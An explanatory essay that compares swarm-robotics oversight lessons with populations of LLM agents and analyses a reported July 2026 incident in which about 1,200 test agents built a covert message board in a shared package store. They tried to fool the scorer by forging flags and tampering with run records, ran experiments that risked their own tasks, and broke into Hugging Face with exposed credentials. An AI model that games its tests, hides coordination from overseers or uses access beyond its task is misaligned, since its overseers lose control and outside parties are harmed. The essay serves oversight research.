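# Where the robot-swarm analogy breaks down for populations of LLM agents

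## Robot swarms, LLM agents and the oversight lessons carried between them

Swarm robotics is a branch of engineering that tries to get useful work out of large groups of fairly simple robots. No central computer directs the robots. Each one acts on what it can sense nearby, and the group's behaviour comes out of many small interactions. The field took its first ideas from ants, termites, bees and flocking birds. Since the 1990s its engineers have learned a fair amount about how such groups fail and how a person might supervise one without following every robot.

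Large language models (LLMs), the trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also run in groups, which people have begun to call swarms. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman and Schranz, 2025) cites OpenAI's Swarm, an experimental software framework for coordinating several LLMs, as a case where the name is used for something that works quite differently from a flock or an ant colony. People who adopt the name can easily adopt advice meant for robot swarms as well, such as watching the group rather than each member. That advice makes sense for someone overseeing two hundred small robots because of certain facts about small robots. Whether it makes sense for two hundred LLM agents depends on whether those facts, or good enough substitutes, are true of the agents.

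### What makes a group of robots a swarm

The definition that many roboticists start from is fairly old. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, described the field as the study of how to design many relatively simple robots so that the group behaviour their designer wants arises from local interactions, both among the robots and with their surroundings. He thought this too loose to stop the term from becoming a buzzword, so he added five criteria:

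1. The robots are autonomous and have bodies that act on the world. A network of fixed sensors does not qualify.
2. There are many of them, or at least the method would work for many. Şahin declined to set a minimum, though he thought most people would accept 10 to 20 as a swarm.
3. They fall into a few large groups of identical robots. Robot football teams mostly fail this criterion, because somebody gives each player a different role before the match.
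4. Each robot is relatively incapable or inefficient at the task on its own.
5. Each robot senses and communicates only locally, and only to a limited extent.

Because of the word "relatively", the fourth criterion does not limit how complex a robot's hardware or software may be. It requires only that the task be hard for one robot, as a large piece of prey is too heavy for one ant, or that a group do it better. As an exception to the fifth criterion, engineers may use a global channel to load a common program onto every robot at once, as long as the robots do not use that channel to coordinate. Şahin meant all five criteria as measures of how swarm-like a system is, not as a pass-or-fail checklist.

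*Swarm robotics* (Brambilla, Ferrante and colleagues, 2013), a review of the field as an engineering discipline, gave a list that later papers often use instead: the robots are autonomous and situated in an environment, sense and communicate locally, have no access to central control or global information, and cooperate on a task. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) applies this list to small boats. Each could sense and communicate over at most 40 metres, while two boats in the same swarm could be more than 200 metres apart, so no boat could know what the whole swarm was doing. Taken together, the two lists define a robot swarm as a large group of fairly simple robots that act on local information, without a central controller, and produce a group behaviour.

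Flocking is the standard example, and it began in computer graphics. In the 1980s an animator who wanted a flock of birds on screen had to script the path of every bird. Reynolds, in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, proposed letting each simulated bird choose its own course. His "boids", as Lawlor, in *Boids*, explains in a university lecture, replace the complexity of a bird's brain with three rules:

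- Separation: steer away from a neighbour that is too close.
- Alignment: adjust your velocity towards the average velocity of your neighbours.
- Cohesion: move towards the average position of your neighbours.

At each time step, every boid calculates the three corrections from the positions and movements of the others within a certain radius, then moves. The boids soon travel as a single mass, although none of the three rules mentions a flock. *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?* (2017) reports that researchers have since produced flocking, foraging, collective transport and collective construction in real robots in the laboratory, and notes that an ant colony contains no "brain" ant.

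The flock is an emergent behaviour, meaning a group behaviour that arises from the members' interactions and isn't contained in any single member's program. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) uses a working definition that also requires an observer to find the pattern interesting by some measure the observer has chosen. People supervising a group can therefore miss an important pattern for a long time because nobody has picked the measure that would reveal it.

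Emergence also makes swarms hard to build. An engineer can program only the individual robots, but the customer wants a particular behavior from the group. Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2020), in *Reflections on the future of swarm robotics*, call this the micro-macro problem and think it is probably the hardest part of the field. Many designers work by trial and error, writing rules for one robot, running the group and changing the rules based on what it does.

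Robots in a swarm can coordinate without sending each other messages. In stigmergy, one robot's work leaves a trace in the shared environment, and that trace prompts further work by the same robot or by others. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé described the mechanism in 1959 from his studies of termites. An ant that has completed a path to food leaves pheromone along it, and later ants tend to choose paths with more pheromone and add their own. The pheromone also evaporates. Computer scientists who turned ant foraging into a search algorithm kept the evaporation because without it the simulated ants can all commit too early to a poor path that happened to get the first few visitors.

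### LLM agents, copies and populations

An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Ordinary software runs the loop, giving the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. When the model's output names a tool and the inputs for it, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model has already received, and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit on time or money.

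Here, "base model" means the finished, trained network that many agents run on. Researchers also use the term more narrowly, for a network that has not yet had its final rounds of training, but for oversight it matters which finished network the agents share. Agents with the same base model are copies. They run on the same network, but they can have different instructions, different tools and very different histories, because each has its own accumulated text. Starting another copy takes more computing time but no new training, so an organisation can go from one agent to several hundred in an afternoon.

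An agent population is many LLM agents that run at the same time and can affect one another, whether or not anyone intended it. Unlike a designed team, a population can form without anyone deciding that its agents belong together. In OpenAI's Swarm framework, as Rahman and Schranz describe it, a developer sets up a team of agents with particular functions, and the agents hand control to one another in sequence.

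Suppose an ordinary software company uses four agents. One developer starts an agent to fix a bug in the billing code, and another starts one to update the documentation. A nightly job launches a third to upgrade old software packages, and the support desk has a fourth that reads customer complaints and opens tickets. Four people or teams set these up at different times for different reasons, and nobody thinks of the agents as a group. But the agents that work on code all have access to the same repository, and the tickets are all in one tracker. Several of the agents also log in with the same service account, because creating separate accounts was a nuisance.

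Now suppose the billing agent cannot get a test to pass. It decides that the test is faulty and adds an instruction to skip it to the repository file where the company keeps notes for agents. The package agent reads the file that night, as its instructions require, and skips the test. The documentation agent comes across the note and writes that the test is obsolete. By the end of the week, the company has stopped checking one aspect of its billing code. No agent has messaged another, because the note served the same function as the pheromone. If all the agents run from one base model, they are also copies, even if the company bought them as separate products from different vendors. Agents affected one another on a far larger scale in the July 2026 incident, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test organised themselves through an unsanctioned message board.

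### Why the comparison attracts people

It is reasonable to look to swarm robotics for lessons about overseeing LLM agents, because in both kinds of group, inspecting one member does not reveal the behaviour that an overseer most needs to know about. (An overseer is the person, team or program that watches agents and can correct or stop them.) You cannot find the flock by reading a boid's three rules. Similarly, someone who reads the billing agent's instructions and log will find a sensible-looking note about a broken test, but not the company's missing check. Much of the current checking of AI systems covers one model or one conversation at a time, and roboticists have spent decades on groups for which that approach is plainly not enough.

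Swarm robotics also has modelling tools that overseers of LLM agents could use. IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, describes in its introduction to the field how engineers model a swarm at two levels. A microscopic model follows every robot and becomes unwieldy as the numbers grow. A macroscopic model describes only the group, often with rate equations, which give the share of robots in each state (searching or carrying, for example) and how that share changes over time. The macroscopic approach would appeal to an overseer who has a thousand agents and no method for overseeing them.

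The two kinds of group can overlap when someone designs a swarm with language models in the robots' place. Rahman and Schranz rebuilt both the boids and the ant algorithm with LLMs. Each boid sent a model three prompts, one for each rule, where the classical version ran a few lines of arithmetic. Lessons from swarm robotics call for some caution, though, because Dorigo and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field had no real-world applications yet, so much of its experience comes from laboratories and simulations.

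### Six oversight lessons and their premises

An oversight lesson is a rule from swarm robotics for supervising groups. Its premise is what must be true of the group's members for the rule to work. Robot designers often leave the premise unstated because they built the robots and know what they are like. Six lessons bear most directly on LLM agents.

1. Watch the group, not each member. An overseer follows totals and rates, as in a macroscopic model, and does not ask which robot is which. The premise is that members are interchangeable: each is simple enough that no single robot can do much that its neighbours could not, so a count leaves out nothing important.

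2. Numbers give robustness. Şahin argued that redundancy makes individual robots dispensable, because another robot can make up for the loss of any one, and Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023), in *Swarm Performance Indicators*, turn the idea into a measurement: a swarm is robust to a given fault if its performance falls by a smaller percentage than the percentage of robots that have failed. The premise is that faults are independent. If three robots each fail on one day in ten for unrelated reasons, all three are out on one day in a thousand, but if a single cause stops all of them, it is one day in ten again.

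3. Limit the signals and you limit the group. In a simulated warehouse that Milner and colleagues describe, robots find the delivery area by broadcasting one number, the seconds since they last had contact with it, and a robot with a parcel heads for the neighbour with the lowest number. The premise is that signals are narrow, so that an engineer who knows every possible signal can work out roughly what the robots are able to arrange among themselves.

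4. Isolate the odd one out. Robots, or an overseer, compare each member with its neighbours and cut off the one whose behaviour departs from the rest. The premise is that the faulty members are a minority and look different from the healthy ones.

5. Trust repeated trials. Şahin noted that chance and the interactions among robots can make two runs differ under exactly the same conditions, so an engineer runs the swarm many times and relies on the spread of results. The premise is that members behave the same when someone is watching, which makes the trials a fair sample of later use.

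6. Let the group settle before you intervene. In the biological systems that inspired the field, Şahin explains, a snowballing effect usually meets a counterweight, typically because some physical resource runs out, and an overseer who reacts to every wobble may end up fighting a correction that was already on its way. The premise is that disturbances die down.

Not all roboticists accept these lessons as they stand. Milner and colleagues complain that researchers often assume a swarm is robust without testing it. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that autonomous robots need mathematical verification in addition to the field or simulation testing that people consider sufficient for many engineered systems.

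### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from robot swarms applies to a population of LLM agents only if the assumption behind it holds for the agents, or if the overseer can replace that assumption with something that serves the same purpose.

Replacing a premise is easiest to see with robots. Suppose the warehouse operator refits the robots with radios that can transmit anything. The signals are no longer narrow, so the rule about limiting signals has lost its premise. The operator could restore that premise by routing every transmission through a filter that passes only a whole number from 0 to 10. The radios could still transmit anything, but the filter would keep the signals narrow, as the old hardware did. The operator would have to build the filter, maintain it and make sure that no robot can get around it, whereas the old limit was built into the equipment. A replaced premise usually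 needs upkeep of this sort, and it can fail.

The test is whether the premises hold, so resemblance to a swarm matters little. LLM agents fail Şahin's first criterion because they have no bodies, but none of the six premises is about bodies. A group of agents could have independent faults without looking anything like a swarm. Another group could have hundreds of members, no leader and coordination through marks in a shared environment, much like a swarm, and still fail several of the premises. Deciding whether a population of agents is a swarm therefore does not settle what its overseer should do.

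A rule can be useful for a reason other than its official premise. Totals may be worth watching even when the members are not interchangeable, if only because a sudden jump in the company's computing bill shows up there first. This fits the test, because the overseer has found a different premise, that trouble costs money, and can ask how often it holds. The risk arises when nobody asks. A rule that has lost its premise keeps producing the same output, so the totals still look steady and the repeated trials still show no problems. An overseer who is reassured by these results may search less hard for trouble than one who had no rule at all.

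## The July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents organised themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran each agent in a sealed environment that was meant to prevent contact with other agents and the internet. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had set the agents up as a group or told them to attack anyone.

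Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from two reports published on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI systems. OpenAI's own technical report deals mainly with the security failures and how it had trained the models. OpenAI drew on the outside investigators' work, so the reports aren't fully independent of each other, though the investigators did not see OpenAI's text before it was published.

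### The test and the models

ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running, is a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a specified flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to know the models' full capabilities.

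Some of the tasks had no solution. It can be hard to tell whether a flaw in a program is exploitable, and the benchmark's developers estimated that in 30 to 40% of their tasks the specified flaw was not. Using a different count, OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had solved in many attempts. The two figures may be compatible, since a model could have passed an impossible task by reaching the flag through a forbidden route if nobody checked the route. The unsolved tasks did much to bring the agents together. They made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

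OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. The exact number isn't public, but if it was 20,000 or more, the 1,200 that used the board were at most 6% of the total. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board. So a typical participant had a task it could not do and plenty of time to keep trying.

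Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model, which OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale. The research model was comparable in scale to Sol, and its training goals included persistence and collaboration among agents. Sol seems to have accounted for a somewhat larger share of the agents on the board than of those in the attack. When OpenAI ran a keyword search for ExploitGym agents that had interacted with the board, 122 of the 1,196 transcripts it found, about 10%, came from Sol. Sol's agents may have been less likely to move from messages to break-ins, but a keyword search and a rough estimate are weak evidence for that.

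### How a package store became a message board

The agents needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI gave them access to a package store, an internal server that keeps copies of common software packages. Every agent used the same store, which did not separate one user's activity from another's. An agent that looked around in it could see traces of what others had fetched.

Agents were already using such traces to communicate before July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, relayed OpenAI's account at the Black Hat security conference, which traced the breach to 7 May, during internal testing of an unreleased model. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 12 May lacked a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and started adding their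 own.

People at OpenAI noticed some of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the store. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it on 6 July, which wiped every message. New runs started on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July there was a message board again.

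The old board may have helped produce the new one, because OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks the old board existed. Wiping the store removed the old notes, but any tendency to leave and look for notes would have stayed in the trained network, which the new agents shared.

An agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, founded the most important board. It had found that it could create folders in the store, and about seven hours later it had concluded that its task was impossible, because nothing in the program ever used the output of the flaw it was supposed to exploit. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the store. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas, so any agent that listed the folders would see the request.

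OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt store to 16:01 that day, seven hours earlier. The gap matches the interval between PHASEONE10841's first test folder and its first request, so the two reports may describe different moments in one agent's work. Wijk and colleagues also found an earlier and much less popular board elsewhere in the store, which PHASEONE10841 did not know about. When replies began to arrive, PHASEONE10841 attributed them in its reasoning to others who had discovered messaging at the same time, and did not recognise that it had helped prompt them.

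Three hours after the first request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The board was gaining members more slowly by then, and the later rise to about 1,200 agents came as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. The group grew partly by contagion and partly because people who didn't know it existed kept supplying new members.

By the end of 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The store held about 1.2 million entries from the board, because agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit it into folder names. The largest category of messages was information and ideas (about 37,000), followed by questions and requests (about 19,000). Most of the sharing was about ways to cheat, though some agents were still looking for honest solutions to their tasks, with help they weren't supposed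 to have.

### The scorer that the agents wanted to fool

An automated scorer decides whether an ExploitGym agent has passed. Within hours of the board's founding, agents had worked out how the test generates its flags. Any of them could then produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted these flags and stopped.

They did not, because they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by an unintended route. (Here "concluded" and "believed" are shorthand for what the agents wrote in their chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it acts.) They called an agent "poisoned" if the correct flag already appeared in its record from cheating. They believed that even a convincing break-in staged later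 would not save a poisoned agent.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, and the flags would have earned full marks. Days of work by hundreds of agents therefore rested on a mistake about the rules. Agents could not easily discover the mistake through the board, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run and it could not return to report its score. They were better at correcting ideas they could test themselves. When some agents announced theories about why their environments kept restarting, others supplied counterexamples, and several theories lost support.

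The belief about the scorer gave agents with different tasks a common aim. A trick that got past the scorer on any task would help all of them, while an answer to one task helped only the agents assigned to it. From 9 July most of the activity went into three general approaches: swapping the target program for an easier one, altering the records of their runs, and interfering with the scoring itself. Some agents assigned parts of this work to others. By 13 July, none of the three had produced a general way past the scorer.

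The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same search. Agents reasoned that datasets on the site, or records of earlier test runs, might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that other people had left exposed online. By the following afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's production systems. Some thought that parts of the test might be running there, though the investigators could find no good evidence behind that belief.

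### Experiments that put an agent's own task at risk

A lone agent could not learn much about a scorer that started only after the agent's run was over. An agent called 49903 saw that the board changed this. An agent could leave a small program behind, submit its answer, and let the program post what it observed to the board when the scorer started. That agent would never see the result and might fail if the program malfunctioned, but other agents would get the information.

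For several of the projects, agents ran what Wijk and colleagues call "self-risking experiments". Some tried to crash their own target program to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If it didn't, the agent had no way to restore the original and would almost certainly fail. Early on, an agent called 53927 volunteered for a test that might halt it for good and promised to report back, but it never did. Within about ten minutes the other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

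In their written reasoning, agents gave several grounds for volunteering, often mixed together. Many had little budget left, and recruiters looked for agents in that position. Many also believed that they were poisoned and so had almost nothing to lose. One agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated until others pressed it to go ahead, and then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but gave way after a message reminded it of its promise and of the hundreds of agents that stood to benefit.

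Agents also refused when the risk to their own results looked too high. Shortly before submitting, agent 49903, which had thought of the method, estimated that using it carried a risk of more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, of spoiling its own result. It also thought the information gained would rarely matter, so it deleted its program and submitted normally. Other agents went through with it and posted what they learned to the board. Early attempts showed only that some process had read the flag. On 11 July, an agent that had received technical help from about half a dozen others managed to report the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

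### Why agents joined the attack

The attack gained members fastest between 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined around that time and tag each transcript with every reason for joining that appeared in the agent's reasoning.

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
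| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

The investigators warn that they had no time to inspect the tags in detail, so small differences between rows mean little. The bottom row is also hard to interpret because its single tag covers both helping others and expecting something in return, two motives that anyone trying to explain the group would want to separate. The tags depend, too, on what agents wrote down, and an agent that took helping others for granted might never have mentioned it.

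The two reports differ on the main motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. In the outside analysis, about 60% of the 100 agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30% were after solutions or records of other runs. The second group's motive is ambiguous, because a record of another run might contain an answer or a clue to the scoring. But many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, and so had no solution to steal, which suggests that they at least were mainly after the scorer.

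In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refrained from particular steps for ethical reasons. Hardly any considered telling a human.

### What the investigators could and could not see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information. It allowed the published text to include only thirty verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, which is why many of the quotations in the report are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

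The investigators' first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When OpenAI later took about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, it could trace only a quarter of them to agents in that set. For the third visit it supplied a much broader collection, which raised the total to about 1,300. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. The final collection is therefore nearly complete for the board, but a few findings rest on smaller samples. For instance, the evidence that agents knew the attack was out of bounds comes from 10 to 30 transcripts.

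Even the full collection covers only agents that interacted with the board. It has no data on the tens of thousands that didn't, so we can't use it to learn why they differed from the participants. OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks and reasoning time are the best evidence on that question, but nobody outside the company has checked them.

The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they left most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case an assistant described an obviously deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without saying explicitly that it was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose. They also suspect that its summaries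 made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

The investigation omitted what matters most for explaining the group. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or any wider pattern of similar incidents. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. Nobody could rerun the episode with one condition changed, as a roboticist would with a puzzling swarm.

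### A collective identity or overlapping interests

Most people now call these agents a "swarm", a word that came from the agents themselves. When one of them found the board, it wrote of a "huge distributed agent swarm" and wondered which part of the work to join. Others wrote "collective", "peers", "team" or "other agents". The press took up the more dramatic terms. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) used "swarms", "sacrifice" and "collective" in a single sentence.

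Some commentators think that the word "swarm" itself influenced the agents' behaviour. They cite evidence that a language model behaves differently depending on what it takes itself to be. An agent that reads messages addressed to members of a swarm may start to reason as a member and write similar messages, which later agents then read. The effect might be stronger among copies of one model, because each new agent would be imitating something very like itself. In ordinary speech "swarm" also suggests locusts, so the label might encourage overwhelming or destructive behaviour as well as cooperation. On this reading, agents made the sacrifices because they put the group before their own tasks.

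There is some support for this in the transcripts. One agent facing a risky experiment wrote that it should "obey collective". But vocabulary is weak evidence about causes. An agent might write "swarm" because it had already decided to cooperate with many other agents and needed a word for them. Separating the two possibilities would require checking whether agents that adopted the word behaved differently afterwards from similar agents that did not. Wijk and colleagues describe twelve searches of the full set of transcripts, none of which looked for this.

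Other commentators prefer a simpler explanation, that each agent was trying to pass its own task and working together was a good way to do it. They think agents helped one another in the hope of getting help back. The agents' common aim fits this explanation well. If a single trick would fool the scorer for everybody, an agent that worked on it was also helping itself, and had reason to share what it knew with others who might finish the job. Agents also tended to prefer work that would help with their own tasks.

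Overlapping aims explain more of the agents' cooperation than exchanged favours do. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades. In one, two agents agreed to guard each other's files in the store in case either crashed. An agent that reports on the scorer by ending its run can't have the favour returned or use the information itself, because it is no longer running. The investigators also saw no sign of free-riding, where an agent benefits from others' work and contributes none of its own. If the agents were acting only out of self-interest, at least some of the 1,200 would be expected to do this.

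OpenAI offers a third explanation, which is that the agents learned the behaviour in training. It trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, on tasks where cooperation helps. In rare cases, agents used improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and the training process rewarded them for it. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. If OpenAI is right, the agents kept helping other agents as they had in training, even though the others were no longer teammates and had different tasks.

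Training also explains the cases that self-interest can't, because agents with a habit of helping will help even when they get nothing in return. The best explanation is probably that overlapping aims drew the agents into the same projects, training to cooperate made them willing to share what they found, and they made sacrifices more readily because they believed they were already poisoned. A shared identity may also have contributed, but the evidence can be explained without it. The training explanation comes from the company that trained the agents, and no outsider has tested it.

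What an overseer should do depends on what held the group together. If it was overlapping aims, removing impossible tasks and fixing the scoring would take away much of the group's reason to exist. If it was a trained habit of helping, the habit would remain after those fixes and reappear wherever agents could find one another.

### How far the case fits the definition of a swarm

An engineer would use the word "swarm" more strictly than the agents or the newspapers did, and by that standard the incident fits best at its beginning. The group formed without a designer planning it or a leader calling it together. One agent asked for help, others found the request, and each decided for itself whether to answer. The coordination was also stigmergic, meaning that agents responded to traces others had left in a shared environment, and at first it took a very pure form. Before any agent had left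 a message in the rebuilt store, agents could tell that others were present from the traces of ordinary package downloads.

The likeness to ants weakened once the agents began to write. The folders contained sentences, often meant for a named agent, whereas a pheromone mark is not addressed to any particular ant. The sentences also did not fade as pheromones do, so old requests and abandoned theories piled up alongside the current ones.

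The group easily meets the swarm criteria of size and similarity, with about 1,200 agents, most of them copies of one model. It also meets Şahin's criterion that each member be "relatively" incapable of the task, because no agent working alone could both observe the scorer and use what it observed. But the agents weren't simple in the way small robots are. One agent found the exposed credentials on 10 July and was the first to extract data from Hugging Face's servers the next morning. Unlike a single boid, which cannot flock, this agent was already a capable intruder on its own.

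The agents most clearly failed to meet the requirement of local information. The small boats could communicate only with others nearby, whereas any agent that listed the folders in the store received the whole board. By the evening of 9 July the list of top-level names alone was about 14 megabytes, far more than an agent could comfortably read, so in practice each one saw only a part. This limit disappeared whenever a post was important enough for everyone to notice. On the morning of 11 July one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems and posted it, and within hours hundreds of others stopped what they were doing.

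## How a single capable agent can steer the group

On 11 July, one agent's post drew hundreds of others into an attack within hours. The first oversight lesson, to watch the group rather than each member, doesn't account for this because it assumes that members are interchangeable. Engineers state this assumption precisely in the equations they use to predict a swarm, and those equations also show where LLM agents break it.

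### Predicting a swarm from its averages

Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan (2005) explain in *A Review of Probabilistic Macroscopic Models for Swarm Robotic Systems* that an engineer writes the rate equations of a macroscopic model by listing the states a robot can be in and estimating how often a robot in one state switches to another. The method suits robots that remember little and react to what they sense, because their next move depends mostly on their present state.

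Suppose a warehouse has 200 robots, each either searching for a parcel or carrying one. In any minute, 30% of the searching robots find a parcel and 10% of the carrying robots deliver theirs. The swarm settles with a quarter of the robots searching, because the two flows are then equal. If the robots act independently, chance typically moves that share by about three percentage points. An overseer who sees 60% of them searching can therefore tell that something is wrong, perhaps a blocked aisle, without identifying any individual robot.

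An activity that spreads from member to member needs a different equation. If x is the share of the group that has joined, a standard model is

dx/dt = b x(1 − x)

The left side is the speed at which the share grows. On the right, x is the share of members who can recruit, and 1 − x is the share still to be recruited. b combines how often two members meet with the chance that a meeting recruits one of them. Growth is slow at first because there are few recruiters, fastest when half the group has joined, and slow again when few members are left to recruit.

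Solving the equation shows that the odds of having joined, x/(1 − x), grow exponentially, by a factor of e^(bt) in time t. The odds are 0.25 at 20% and 9 at 90%, which is 36 times as high. The natural logarithm of 36 is about 3.6, so the group takes about 3.6/b to go from 20% to 90%. If b is 0.5 per hour, that is about seven hours.

The equation uses one fixed value of b for the whole group. This is reasonable for small robots because their b depends on radio range, driving speed and a few lines of code that the engineer wrote, and no robot can change those for the others.

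### One discovery that changes the rate for everyone

Suppose an overseer has 500 agents, and a fifth of them have taken up an unwanted activity. She estimates b at 0.05 per hour from the past few days, so she expects the activity to reach 90% of the group in about three days. Then one agent finds a method that works and posts it where all the others can read it. This makes joining much more attractive, and b rises to 0.5. The activity will now reach 90% in about seven hours, a change she could not have predicted from the earlier totals.

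Something like this happened on the board. At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, an agent called 38148c uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return unrelated data. A second agent reproduced the trick and posted it. A third, called MARB051, dropped its own project, raised an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack spread. About 20% of them were taking part in activity against Hugging Face when the discovery was confirmed. That share then rose to more than 90%, though some agents may have joined only briefly.

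We could fit a value of b to that climb afterwards, but the equation may have the wrong form. It assumes that members recruit one another in separate meetings, whereas hundreds of agents could read the same post. If everyone learns from one announcement, a better model is dx/dt = a(1 − x), where a is the rate at which agents that haven't yet joined respond to the news. Growth is then fastest at the beginning, so an overseer doesn't get the warning that a slow start would have given her.

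The attack fits neither curve well. Participation rose steeply from about 6 a.m., new members joined fastest between 8 and 9 a.m., and around noon hundreds more agents switched to the attack as the group tried to run its own code on Hugging Face's machines. With a fixed rate, either equation gives only one peak. The second surge makes more sense if the agents were responding to what others had just found or were about to try, which would have kept changing the rate.

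A rate equation also needs a complete list of states before anyone can count the members in each. The warehouse robots only search or carry, because their program contains nothing else. An overseer of the July test might have listed "working on the task", "stuck" and "finished", but she would have had no reason to list "uploading malicious datasets to another company". She might have counted hundreds of agents as "working" the whole time they were moving from one forbidden project to another.

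### A coordinator and the notes it inherited

Agents could also gain influence without making discoveries. About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, PHASEONE10841, but a much larger remaining budget. OpenAI has redacted part of the agent's name, so it is called "the coordinator" here. The coordinator asked the founder for its full notes. The founder reasoned that the coordinator could take over the research, and posted a compressed file of its own findings and projects.

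The coordinator relied on some of its predecessor's work without checking it. In its reasoning, it noted that it didn't need to inspect a piece of source code because its predecessor already had. It then began assigning work, and the agents that accepted it often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. If several hundred agents had shared the task of assigning work equally, each would have sent a small fraction of 1%.

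Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. These percentages are rough because the investigators had to combine two ways of deciding what counted as an assignment. They also sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work from the coordinator, directly or through others. Because the sample is so small, the true share of agents could be anywhere from about a sixth to about a half.

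The scorer experiments are better evidence that the coordinator changed what the group did than the number of assignments it sent, because the other agents might have done the assigned work anyway. The experiments largely stopped after the first attempts on the morning of 9 July. They resumed when the coordinator made them a priority, put a series of agents in charge and told those agents to recruit volunteers. The revived project produced the partial scorer command on 11 July.

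The coordinator's preferences also affected what the agents on the board worked on. More than 15% of the coordinator's assignments concerned tampering with the records of agents' runs, a subject that made up a smaller share of the board's overall activity. But assigning a project did not guarantee its success. The coordinator put one agent in charge of finding out why the agents' environments kept restarting, and that agent made little progress.

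The coordinator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face either. The idea seems to have come from the founder, which noticed a restricted dataset on the site on 9 July and asked the board whether anyone had login credentials. The agent 38148c took up the search the next day, probably on an assignment from MARB051. Two other agents, JAN183411 and LILY, directed much of the attack once it was under way. JAN183411 had been the first to run its own code on the company's servers. The coordinator gave out some assignments, hoping that Hugging Face's systems might lead to the test's target programs, and seemed to lose interest when they did not.

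Anyone looking for a single ringleader would therefore have picked a different agent on each of three days. Influence went to whichever agent had a useful discovery, a large budget or a plan that others could join, and it could outlast the agent that started something, because the notes remained. (What happened when most of the coordinators stopped running at once is a question about stopping a population.)

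At least three agents seem to have found ways to forge the output of their own commands before the agent whose method became popular, but hardly any others copied them. The agent whose method spread had posted a ready-made package, while at least two of the earlier agents apparently had not. A third agent's run ended about 22 seconds after it succeeded, probably because it had crashed its own environment. An agent steers the group by sharing something others can use, so an overseer who looks only for unusually capable agents will miss part of how this happens.

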